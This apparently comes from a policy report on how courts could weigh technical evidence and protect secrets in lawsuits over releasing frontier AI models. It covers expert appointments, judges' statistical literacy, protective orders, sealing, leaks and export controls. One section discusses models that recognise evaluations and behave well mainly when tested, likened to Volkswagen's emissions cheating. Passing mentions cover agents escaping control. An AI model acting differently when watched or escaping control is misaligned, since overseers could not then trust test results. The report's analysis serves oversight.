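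The best evidence on court-appointed experts is old. For *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Of these, 86, or 20 per cent, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and just over half of those had done so only once. Yet 87 per cent of the judges who answered the question thought such an expert could be useful in some cases. Twenty years later, an economist whom Judge Richard Posner had appointed to advise on damages still described the practice as rare (Sidak 2013, *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*).

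Cecil and Willging also asked 81 judges why courts don't appoint experts more often. Fifty said that they considered an appointment extraordinary, and 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties, not the judge, produce the evidence. Funding was another obstacle. Outside criminal and land-condemnation cases, the judge generally has no public funds for the expert and must charge the parties, one of which may be paying for testimony that defeats its case. Judges also tended to notice that they needed help only when the trial was about to start.

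Neutral experts have great influence once appointed. In 51 of 58 cases, the outcome matched the expert's advice, and in only two did it go against it. Part of the reason is that judges appoint experts when the other evidence is evenly balanced or missing, so almost any further evidence would decide the case. In 21 of the 51 cases, the judges added that the expert's opinion wasn't the only factor, or even the main one. Even so, choosing the expert may come close to deciding the case. Judges reported finding experts easily, largely through personal and professional contacts. That would be a poor method for frontier AI, where most people who know the models well work or used to work for a developer, depend on one for access, or campaign about the risks. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Willging, 1986) describes a safer method, in which professional bodies supply a list of names and each side strikes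 out some.

One of the cases in the 1993 study resembles a release dispute. Opponents of a new school for children with multiple disabilities claimed that the site lay on an earthquake fault. Leading experts contradicted each other, and the judge thought they had become advocates. He could have ruled that the opponents hadn't proved their case, but the defendants had refused to allow the testing that might have proved it. After the trial he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and he let construction go ahead. He could decide the case without a geologist's training because a test could answer the question and he had the power to order it.

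Panels of neutral experts can settle larger disputes, though slowly. In the early 1990s, American juries awarded millions of dollars to women who blamed silicone breast implants for diseases of the immune system. The judge coordinating the federal cases appointed four scientists in 1996 to review the research. In late 1998 they reported that the research didn't show a link between the implants and these diseases, and a committee of the Institute of Medicine reached the same conclusion in 1999. By then the largest manufacturer, Dow Corning, had been in bankruptcy for four years.

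### What the Reference Manual tells judges about AI

Federal judges also have a reference book on scientific evidence, which the Federal Judicial Center (the courts' research and training body) publishes with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) is the first edition with a guide to AI. In February 2026 the Center dropped the chapter on climate science from its version after Republican state attorneys general objected. A chapter that took a position on catastrophic AI risk might meet the same response.

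In the *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) tell judges that they don't need to know how to code but do need to know good questions to ask. These include what the system was designed for, whether anyone is now using it for something else, and what data the developer trained and tested it on. Most of the examples concern AI that produces evidence, such as a face match, or AI in products and sentencing tools. A dispute over whether to release a model is a different problem, but much of the advice still applies.

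They warn that precedent won't settle much, because each AI system has its own algorithm, data and purpose. Once courts had accepted DNA analysis, by contrast, later judges could largely rely on that. Dellefave (2026), a litigator, concludes that lawyers should expect a new dispute over every application in every context. A court's finding that one model was safe to release would be weak evidence about its successor, even if the same company made both.

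Baker and Hobart also go through the Daubert factors and find problems with each. A judge has to decide whether to test the algorithm, the training data or the whole system. A diagnosis can be checked against whether the patient had the disease, but a prediction of someone's future behaviour has no fixed answer to check it against. They doubt that outsiders can review a system credibly without access to its weights and data. Operating standards, where they exist, are voluntary.

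A Stanford program that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis illustrates the value of review. It seemed to outperform doctors, but outside researchers found that it was partly relying on marks at the edge of the image that showed which type of machine had taken it. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the type of machine predicted disease without being a sign of it. A judge who asked only for the program's accuracy would have been given a correct figure and been misled by it.

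### How often judges get it right

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the Daubert test. Most supported the gatekeeping role, but only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong, and only 4 per cent clearly understood error rates. They did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which require less knowledge of statistics.

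Experts can be just as confused. A judge in Skene (2018), in *Up to the courts*, recalls asking a witness for the error rate of his method. The witness said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) notes that earlier studies found judges using error rates less than the other factors, and considers whether they assess error more broadly, by looking for mistakes in the expert's work instead of a number. That approach would be sensible if judges can spot the mistakes.

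*The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested whether judges can tell sound research from flawed research. In the study, 144 Florida judges read about a sexual harassment case in which an expert wanted to present a psychology experiment. Some judges received a sound experiment. Others received one with no control group, one that did not separate two possible causes, or one in which the person running it knew which result was wanted. Only 17 per cent of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and neither the flaws nor publication in a peer-reviewed journal made a reliable difference. Judges with scientific training were somewhat better at recognising the sound experiment.

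Jurors do little better. In a similar experiment with 248 members of the public, the same researchers found in 2009 that people rated a study lower when it lacked a control group but missed the other two flaws.

Experiments like these measure whether someone spots a planted mistake after reading a few pages. A real judge has months, and opposing lawyers who are paid to point out mistakes, as in patent cases. Since 1996 judges, not juries, have interpreted the claims that define what a patent covers, often with technical evidence from both sides. In the first years after that change, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, found that the trial judge had misinterpreted terms in 33 per cent of the cases appealed to it. Losing parties are more likely to appeal doubtful rulings, so the error rate across all cases was probably lower. The figure also counts every disagreement as the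 trial judge's mistake, although Federal Circuit judges often disagreed among themselves.

Experience has a smaller effect than reformers hoped. *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication* (Kesan and Ball, 2011) compared judges who had handled 21 patent cases in the previous three years with judges who had handled one. The experienced judges finished about a month sooner, or roughly 10 per cent faster. Kesan and Ball concluded that there was a "real but moderate case" for a specialised trial court. Most judges had little chance to gain this experience, since 80 per cent of patent cases went to judges who had handled 50 or fewer over eight years.

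Sipe's *Experts, Generalists, Laypeople, and the Federal Circuit* (2019) compared how often the Federal Circuit upheld different decision-makers' findings in more than 2,000 cases about whether patents were valid. The court upheld findings by the patent office's technically trained judges more often than findings by trial judges, especially on questions of fact. A trial judge's previous patent experience made no apparent difference. The court upheld juries' findings most often, although jurors had the least training.

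Appeal judges must accept a jury's finding if substantial evidence supports it, and a jury gives no reasons for them to fault, so the rate at which they uphold jury findings doesn't show that juries understand technology best. Appeal judges also defer to the patent office's findings, so some of its advantage may come from the rules of review and not from expertise. How often findings are upheld is a poor measure of how often they are correct, but researchers rarely have a better one because the right answer is seldom known independently. Cases such as the breast implant litigation, in which later science showed who was right, are too few to produce an error rate.

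Specialists also bring their own biases. In *Expertise, Experience, and Ideology on Specialized Courts*, Miller and Curry studied Federal Circuit rulings from 1997 to 2007 on whether inventions were too obvious to patent. Judges' political ideology influenced their votes, more strongly among those who had been patent experts before they joined the court. Some European courts accept that risk to gain technical knowledge. The Unified Patent Court, which has served much of the EU since 2023, seats engineers and scientists beside lawyers. No court does this for AI. In suits against the government, the agency's technical staff supply some of this knowledge. The appeal judges David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal disagreed in the 1970s about how closely judges should study an agency's science.

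### Evidence about AI models

The developer usually has the most evidence about a model, because it can test the version without safeguards and read the logs, but it also chooses the tests. If a company reports that its model can break into a well-defended network, a judge should take that seriously, because the company had good reason to prefer a different result. A failure to break in is weaker evidence, because someone with better tools, better prompts or more time might succeed with the same model.

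Reassuring test results also leave statistical uncertainty. If a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 independent tests, the true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 incidents. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by running more tests, but the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

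Models can increasingly tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from each. Given one of each, the best model would have identified the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then. If a model behaves well mainly when the situation looks like a test, the 0.3 per cent figure is meaningless, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

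Judges have already dealt with cars that behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to detect an emissions test and run cleanly during it, but on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for an AI model would be logs of ordinary use, but if nobody outside the company has used the model, the only such logs come from the company's own staff. Fault would also be harder to prove, because a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software on purpose.

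Outside evaluators remove some of the conflict of interest, but they still depend on the developer for access. The terms can limit their testing time and what they may publish. When METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. A judge should ask any evaluator which version of the model it tested, whether the safeguards were on, and who could change the report. The scope of an expert's assignment also matters. Russell's role in Musk's trial, as eWeek noted, didn't include assessing OpenAI's internal safety policies.

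All this evidence ages quickly. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, tracks models by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. METR found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Musk's federal case took 21 months from filing to verdict. If that rate had held throughout, the horizon would have doubled almost six times, since

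21 / 3.6 ≈ 5.83, and 2^5.83 ≈ 57.

At the faster estimated rate, the length of tasks that models could complete would have grown about 57-fold over the 21 months of the case. METR's 2025 estimate was slower, a doubling every seven months, which gives a factor of eight. The true figure probably lies in between. Even Anthropic's expedited case in Washington lasted 200 days, long enough for task length to grow about three and a half times at the faster rate. Musk's first complaint asked a judge to declare GPT-4 to be AGI, and OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT a year before the jury's verdict in the second case.

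Some facts go out of date more slowly. A particular model's weights don't change, so a finding that it can write working attack code will remain true. A finding about what attackers could do without the model is the most likely to become outdated, because they will soon have other models. An order to delay release could be justified in March and pointless by December, even if all the judge's findings about the model itself were correct.

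A judge who applied the Daubert factors strictly to this evidence might exclude much of it. Nobody can test a prediction that a model will or won't cause a catastrophe within two years, and no expert has a record of such predictions from which to calculate an error rate. If the judge excludes both sides' experts, the company wins, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. Strict screening keeps out speculation, but it also makes the plaintiff bear the risk of the uncertainty.

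### Choosing between experts who don't know

The standard defence of generalist judges is that they only need to choose between experts who know the science, and that lawyers help them do so by attacking each expert's reasoning, data and motives. The Illinois judge who closed the Wilsonville landfill was not a geologist, but he believed the experts who were right.

Learned Hand argued in a 1901 article that jurors can't judge between experts, because experts are called to supply knowledge that jurors lack. As a judge in 1911, ruling on a patent for purified adrenaline, he complained that the law let a man with no knowledge of chemistry decide such questions, and asked "how long shall we continue to blunder along" without impartial scientific help. His ruling nonetheless influenced American patents on natural substances for about a century.

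Hand's objection is that the judge may choose the wrong expert. With AI there is also the possibility that neither expert knows. Suppose two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. Let q be the chance that the judge picks the better-informed expert, and r the chance that this expert is right. The chance of a correct ruling is then

q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r).

When two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a judge who picks the better expert 80 per cent of the time will rule correctly 77 per cent of the time if that expert is right 95 per cent of the time. If the better expert is right only 55 per cent of the time, the same judge will rule correctly 53 per cent of the time, and always picking the better expert would raise that only to 55 per cent. Tutorials, advisers and specialised courts all try to help judges pick the better expert, which helps very little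 when that expert is right only slightly more than half the time.

So the defence works only for some questions in a release case. Specialists can find out whether a company isolated its test environment, whether its monitoring worked, or whether a model can exploit a particular flaw. They mostly can't find out whether releasing the model will cause more attacks than it prevents over the next two years. Koehler (2018), who calls Daubert's guidance "sensible, but vague", recommends that judges look to the wider scientific community when assessing expert methods. That advice suits fingerprint analysis better than frontier AI, where the wider community disagrees about these forecasts and often relies on the same few published tests, and where ten experts who have all read one company's report provide little more evidence than one.

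Cross-examination can reveal this if the judge insists on it. A judge can order the experts to write down together what they agree on, how confident they are, and what result would change their minds. If they name a result that a test could produce within weeks, the judge can order the test, as in the school case. If they can't name one, the judge has learned that the forecast is mostly opinion and will have to decide the point on the burden of proof.

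The developer controls access to the model, just as the defendants in the school case controlled the site. If the developer refused a test that both experts thought decisive, it would have a weak argument that the plaintiff hadn't proved the danger. American judges can generally infer that evidence a party withholds would have hurt that party's case, and they could do so here without knowing anything about machine learning.

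## Giving a court technical secrets without leaking them

A developer that refuses to let a court's experts examine its model will usually argue that the evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to hand over. This is true of a few kinds of evidence, but a company can make the same argument to hide records that are merely embarrassing. A judge therefore has to sort the material before deciding how to protect it.

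### What would do harm if it leaked

The simplest way to sort the material is by who a leak would hurt. If it would hurt only the company, ordinary court secrecy is usually enough, because money can make up for most of the damage. If it would hurt people outside the case, there may be nobody in the case who could compensate them.

| Material | What a leak could do | What a court usually needs |
|---|---|---|
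| Weights | Let anyone with enough computing power run the model and strip out its safeguards, permanently | Results from running the model on the developer's machines |
| Security architecture: how the company stores the weights, who can reach them, where the gaps are | Help a thief take the weights | A finding on whether the protections match what the company promised |
| Tests of weapons-related ability | The scores reveal little, but the questions and the model's best answers might teach someone | Scores, methods and test conditions |
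| Unpatched flaws in other people's software | Give attackers targets until the owners repair them | How many there are, how serious they are, and whether the owners know |
| Source code, training methods, data lists | Help rivals, including careless ones | Inspection by vetted experts |
| Policies, minutes, staff messages, incident counts | Embarrass the company or lose it the case | The documents themselves |

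A judge can set an end date for keeping an unpatched flaw secret, because the flaw stops being dangerous soon after the owners repair it. Many documents are only partly sensitive. If one paragraph of a company's board minutes describes a gap in its defences, the company can black out that paragraph and produce the rest. When Bonta complains that OpenAI sent him a few dozen redacted messages, a judge can settle the dispute by reading the originals in camera, meaning in private. OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times hurts its reputation but doesn't help anyone attack a computer.

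### A protective order, clause by clause

Litigants in Silicon Valley usually start with the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, a template for cases that involve trade secrets or valuable code. It has no force in the state court where the nonprofits and Bonta sued, but the parties there could adopt it. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, says such orders aim to keep sensitive information from the public and from the people who make a competitor's business decisions. A release case needs stronger protection because the threat comes from thieves and foreign intelligence services.

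The template has up to three tiers. The other side's lawyers and experts can see "confidential" material, as can employees who need to. "Attorneys' eyes only" material is off limits to those employees, except in some cases an in-house lawyer with no role in competitive decisions. An optional tier for source code excludes even that lawyer. Model weights are numbers, not code, so the parties should name them explicitly in that tier. The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive is less strict, because it requires that courts let at least one person from each party see the evidence.

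The template bans indiscriminate labelling, so companies can't give everything the top label. If a label is challenged, the company has about three weeks to ask the judge to uphold it, or it loses the label. The company must also prove that the label is justified.

An expert who wants to see the top tiers must disclose their CV, current employers, and the past five years of funding and court testimony. The company then has 14 days to object, and to do so it must show that the risk outweighs the other side's need. But the template excludes anyone who has ever worked for a party or a party's competitor. In a suit against five leading AI companies, that would rule out a large share of the people who understand frontier models. A judge could relax the rule to admit people who left more than a year or two ago.

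This vetting checks for commercial conflicts and barely addresses security. The lawyers and experts must keep the material "in a secure manner", and a footnote suggests that passwords may be appropriate in certain circumstances. These precautions are far too weak for anything in the first four rows of the table.

Experts read source code on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked room, and can't copy anything. The company may watch them, but only to prevent copying. This works for code because people can read it, but nobody learns much by reading a model's weights, and running a large model takes far more hardware than one computer in a lawyer's office. The equivalent for a model is a restricted account on the developer's servers.

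Lawyers may ask for paper copies of short passages of code they need for a filing or for questioning a witness, but not to read the code at leisure. They must lock the copies away and can't scan them. According to K&L Gates' *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, the court in that 2013 patent case kept the template's printing rules and refused to let the plaintiff make electronic copies. The same rules would suit transcripts of a model's most dangerous answers.

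Anyone who has seen the other side's top-tier technical material may not help write or amend related patents until two years after the case ends. This "prosecution bar" exists because people can't unlearn what they have read and might use it without meaning to. With AI, the bigger worry is an expert who learns a lab's training methods and then joins a rival. A judge could bar the expert from such a job too, but few good researchers would accept two years away from their field to be a witness. They would be more likely to accept a shorter ban on one narrow subject.

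An optional clause covers export controls. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. The company producing the material identifies what is controlled, and the receiving side must make sure no foreign lawyer or expert sees it without permission. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, so a plaintiff could lose its best witness. A judge should therefore require the company to state which rule applies to each document and, if a licence is needed, leave time in the schedule to get one.

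A side that leaks a secret must tell the owner immediately, try to retrieve the copies and ask whoever received them to sign the order. It doesn't have to warn anyone else, so the maker of a program with an unpatched flaw might never learn that the details had leaked. When the case ends, everyone must return or destroy the material within 60 days, but the lawyers may keep archive copies of filings, transcripts and expert reports, even if these contain secrets. That exception is harmless enough in a patent case, but a release case should drop it, because otherwise an expert report on how to get past a model's safeguards would sit in several law firms' archives for years.

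### Sealing and the public's right of access

Documents that the parties exchange in discovery normally stay between them, but once a lawyer files one in support of an argument, the public has a presumptive right to read it. The Supreme Court recognised this right, with exceptions for things like business secrets, in *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978). The right still applies when the parties have agreed on a protective order. Under the template order, a party that wants a filing sealed must ask the judge separately and justify sealing each part.

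How hard it is to seal technical evidence depends on the filing. In the Ninth Circuit, "good cause" is enough to seal papers in a discovery dispute, but sealing papers that bear on the merits takes "compelling reasons". In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), car owners sought a preliminary injunction requiring Chrysler to warn drivers about a faulty power part, and the appeals court held that the stricter test applied to the sealed papers. A request to halt a model's release is the same kind of motion, so the stricter test would cover its safety evidence. California's state judges must find that an overriding interest would probably be harmed without sealing and that no less restrictive measure would protect it. A list of unpatched flaws would meet either test, but most board minutes would not.

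The template has two gaps that matter for dangerous material. If a judge refuses to seal a document, the party that wanted to use it may file it publicly. In a release case, the judge should let that party withdraw it instead. The template also leaves the use of protected material at trial to a separate agreement or order, so the parties have to settle that question well before the trial begins.

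The usual compromise is to file two versions, one redacted for the public and the other under seal, as OpenAI did in October 2026 with a brief in its copyright case with the New York Times. Some sealed material comes out later. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes records opened by September 2026, including a message in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from products like his. This message belongs in the last row of the table, and the public was right to see it. Secrecy can be unfair to a party. In the 1979 case over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, the editors couldn't read parts of the government's evidence against them. Classified material is subject to its own rules.

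### Trade secrets in court

The lawsuit that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, filed against Uber in February 2017 shows how much a judge can do with secret technology. Waymo said that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a company that Uber then bought. California requires a plaintiff to identify its trade secrets with reasonable particularity before it can search the other side's files for them, so that it can't search first and then decide what was stolen. Waymo listed 121 trade secrets, and Judge William Alsup, who later held the climate tutorial, made it cut the list to fewer than ten for trial.

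In May 2017 Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from lidar, the laser sensors in dispute. He also let Waymo's lawyers and one expert inspect Uber's lidar work. At trial in February 2018, he sent the press and public out of the courtroom when witnesses had to describe the technology. The companies settled on the fifth day of trial for Uber shares worth about $245 million.

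Waymo won that access because it had strong evidence of the downloads. Musk's xAI never got that far in its failed trade-secret suit against OpenAI, and the judge gave it no further chance to rewrite the complaint, according to Law360.

Criminal cases are harder, because a defendant can lose his freedom and has a stronger right to see the evidence. The federal trade-secrets statute, 18 U.S.C. 1835, requires judges to take whatever steps are necessary to keep the secrets confidential. Prosecutors can appeal an order to disclose a secret without waiting for the verdict. Since 2016, the owner has also had the right to explain its interest in secrecy to the judge under seal before any disclosure.

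In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that run Google's AI data centres. The indictment described the secrets by category without giving the technical content. At trial, prosecutors had to be more specific because they had to prove that the information was secret and valuable.

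Prosecutors can avoid revealing a trade secret to defendants when they charge only an attempt or a conspiracy. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), which concerned a plot to buy the process for making a cancer drug, a federal appeals court held that the defendants didn't need to see the real process, because they were guilty if they had tried to steal what they believed was a secret.

Section 1835 would give limited help in a release case. It covers proceedings under the trade-secrets statute, so it doesn't apply to a UCL or nuisance claim. It also protects trade-secret owners, and if a company's model finds a flaw in someone else's software, that flaw isn't obviously the company's trade secret.

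### Training data and 20 million chats

The most useful precedents for getting evidence out of an AI company come from copyright cases. In 2024, lawyers for a group of authors agreed with OpenAI on terms for inspecting its training data on a computer without internet access at its San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI had never let outsiders view the data before, according to Futurism. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge adopted the terms as a court order.

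The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, and the two sides there worked out a much more detailed version for Microsoft's data. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) sets the following terms:

- Visitors give five days' notice, show government identification and sign a log.
- They bring in no phones, cameras or drives.
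- They type notes on a separate computer, and may record statistics and file names but not the data itself.
- Microsoft can watch from outside the room, only to prevent copying, and must provide an unmonitored room nearby where the visitors can talk.
- Visitors can install their own software if Microsoft approves it, and can run searches around the clock with prior notice.
- To take a passage away they must request it by file and line number, and Microsoft has seven business days to produce it or object.

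Most of this would also apply to an expert testing a model. The rule on monitoring matters most, because a developer that could read the expert's questions as she typed them would learn the other side's case in advance. If she tested the model on the developer's own servers, someone would have to keep the logs where the company's lawyers couldn't reach them.

The dispute over ChatGPT conversations is closer to what a release case would need, because it concerned logs of ordinary use. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order itself created a security risk, since it preserved conversations that users thought had been deleted. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the continuing duty to preserve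 logs in October.

Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99 per cent had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, leaving fewer than 2,000 that did, and offered to search for the relevant ones itself. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026, including her refusal of that offer. He wrote that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

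The offer to search had some merit because it would have kept millions of irrelevant private chats out of lawyers' hands, but the publishers couldn't have checked a search that OpenAI designed. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against repeating copyrighted text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

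The logs gave the two sides a measured rate of copying to argue about. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million chats, or 1.2 per million, according to the company's brief as reported in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates. The judge was still considering summary judgment in early November.

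A random sample that large would be valuable in a release case. By the rule that gives a ceiling of 0.3 per cent after 1,000 clean tests, 20 million clean chats would give a ceiling of about 0.15 dangerous chats per million. That ceiling holds only if the search can recognise a dangerous chat. The chats would also need more protection than the ones in this sample did, because the dangerous ones might contain usable instructions.

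None of this helps if a company conceals what it has. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work. OpenAI will have had a chance to respond. If the accusation is true, the publishers argued about access for two years without knowing what to ask for.

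### When the law requires publication

California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, raises a different problem because it requires disclosure to the public. Since January 2026, developers have had to post a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it. Systems used only for security are exempt, so a developer could withhold the summary for a model dedicated to finding software flaws, but not for a general model that is also good at finding them.

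xAI sued on 29 December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that the state was taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak, and using terms too vague to follow. The day after filing, it published a short summary of its own that it said gave away no secrets.

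Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). He held that xAI had standing because it had complied only partly and the state hadn't ruled out enforcing the law against it. On the property claim, he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had written about AI companies in general and never alleged that its own data or cleaning methods were unusual. On the speech claim, Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, information that helps customers choose a product, which the state can regulate more freely than other speech. This claim came closest to succeeding, but he found only a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which isn't enough for a preliminary injunction.

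xAI's difficulty on the property claim looks like a trap, because it seems to require a company to reveal its secrets in order to prove that it has any. But sealing exists for exactly this situation, and xAI could have described a few datasets to the judge privately. The law on compensation is also less favourable than its complaint suggests. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that a company which hands data to the government knowing that it may become public can't complain of a taking. xAI could reply that Monsanto was choosing to apply for a pesticide licence, and that California's law reaches back to models released since 2022, before it existed.

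The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and hadn't ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The state's answer matters beyond training data because a legislature could use the same reasoning to require summaries of safety tests. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state on the ground that large developers control nearly all the information about their own systems. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the law as modest on its face. That seems right, and a general summary of data sources would not help an attacker. The disclosure duty stays in force during the appeal, and Bernal has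 paused the rest of the case.

### How secrets got out

In August 2008, three MIT students were about to explain flaws in the Boston subway's fare cards at a hacker conference in Las Vegas. They had just given the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, which runs the subway, a confidential report on the flaws. The authority sued on 8 August to stop the talk, and its lawyers attached the report to their public court papers. The next day, a judge ordered the students not to reveal anything that would help people cheat the fare system. Anyone with access to the court's website could still download the report, which contained more detail than the talk would have, and the conference had already handed out the students' slides on CDs.

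Ten days later a second judge let the order lapse. The authority relied on a federal hacking statute, and he doubted that giving a talk counted as sending harmful code to a computer. The leak happened because a lawyer in a hurry filed the wrong material, not because of theft or a mistake by the first judge. Requests to halt a release are just as rushed, and a clerk or judge who checked emergency filings before they became public could prevent this mistake.

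In Apple's patent lawsuit against Samsung, a protective order allowed only outside lawyers to see Apple's licence deals with Nokia and others, but the terms still leaked. In 2012 Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, sent Samsung a draft expert report without blacking out all of the terms, and more than 50 Samsung employees got access to them. Nokia found out the following year when, by its account, a Samsung executive mentioned the terms in a negotiation between the two companies. In January 2014 the judge ordered Quinn Emanuel to pay more than $2 million in legal costs, though he found the mistake wasn't deliberate. That more or less compensated Apple and Nokia. If the report had revealed how to get around a model's safeguards, the payment would not have protected the people at risk.

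The courts' own computers are another weak point. In January 2021 the federal judiciary announced an apparent breach of its electronic filing system, linked to the hack of the software company SolarWinds. Courts began accepting "highly sensitive" documents only on paper or on a secure device, and storing them on computers with no network connection. National guidance suggested that sealed filings in many civil cases wouldn't qualify for this treatment. In 2022 the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee disclosed that three hostile foreign groups had breached the filing system in early 2020.

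In August 2025 the judiciary acknowledged further attacks, which it called sophisticated and persistent, and the New York Times reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible. Judge Michael Scudder had told Congress two months earlier that the system was outdated and needed replacing. The judiciary plans to do this in stages. After the attacks, several trial courts went back to accepting sealed documents only on paper.

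California's state courts use separate systems, which aren't obviously safer. A ransomware attack in July 2024 closed all 36 courthouses in Los Angeles County for a day. In either court, the parties to a release case should ask at the start to keep their most dangerous exhibits off the filing system, because sealing a document online doesn't protect it from hackers.

### Letting fewer people see less

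The number of people with access matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who sees a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it during the case, by carelessness or otherwise. With five people the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent, and with 30 it is about 26 per cent, since

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05 and 1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26.

A large lawsuit with several companies, their law firms and their experts passes 30 people easily.

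The easiest way to reduce the number of people who see a dangerous document is to have the company summarize it in general terms and the lawyers argue from the summary. But the court then has to rely on the company to summarize accurately. In a copyright case against Meta, plaintiffs complained that the company had listed only nine magazine issues, over 17 years, as training material. The judge said the figure seemed "rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A judge can make summaries more trustworthy by checking a random sample against the originals in camera. Because the company doesn't know which ones the judge will check, it has good reason to make all of them accurate.

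A neutral inspector is better when the originals are too technical for the judge to check. The inspector examines the security architecture or the raw test answers and reports only on agreed questions, such as whether the company had isolated the test environment on a given date. Both sides should agree on the questions first and be able to question the inspector about the methods, but they still depend on one person's competence and independence.

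The third design keeps everything at the developer's office, where an expert for the plaintiff runs agreed tests on the model using the company's own machines and takes away only the results. The risk to the weights is then very small, because a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, and 20 yes-or-no answers can carry at most 20 bits. But a single sentence can reveal an unpatched flaw, and a rival with enough of the model's answers can train its own model to imitate it. So the judge should cap the number of questions, and someone neutral should read the free-text answers before they leave the building.

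This design also leaves a developer with few good reasons to refuse. If its lawyers say that no outsider can safely see the weights, the judge can agree with them and order the test anyway.

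## Export-control orders against AI models

The US government can take a model off the market without suing anyone. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Protect Democracy's complaint in a later lawsuit, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Within hours it had switched off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide. The department relied on export-control law, which mostly deals with goods that cross a border.

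### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the regulations and issues licences. Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on the item, the country or the customer. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and an Entity List of foreign organisations that generally can't receive American exports without a licence. It can also require a licence because of what a buyer might do with an item, such as give it to a military intelligence service.

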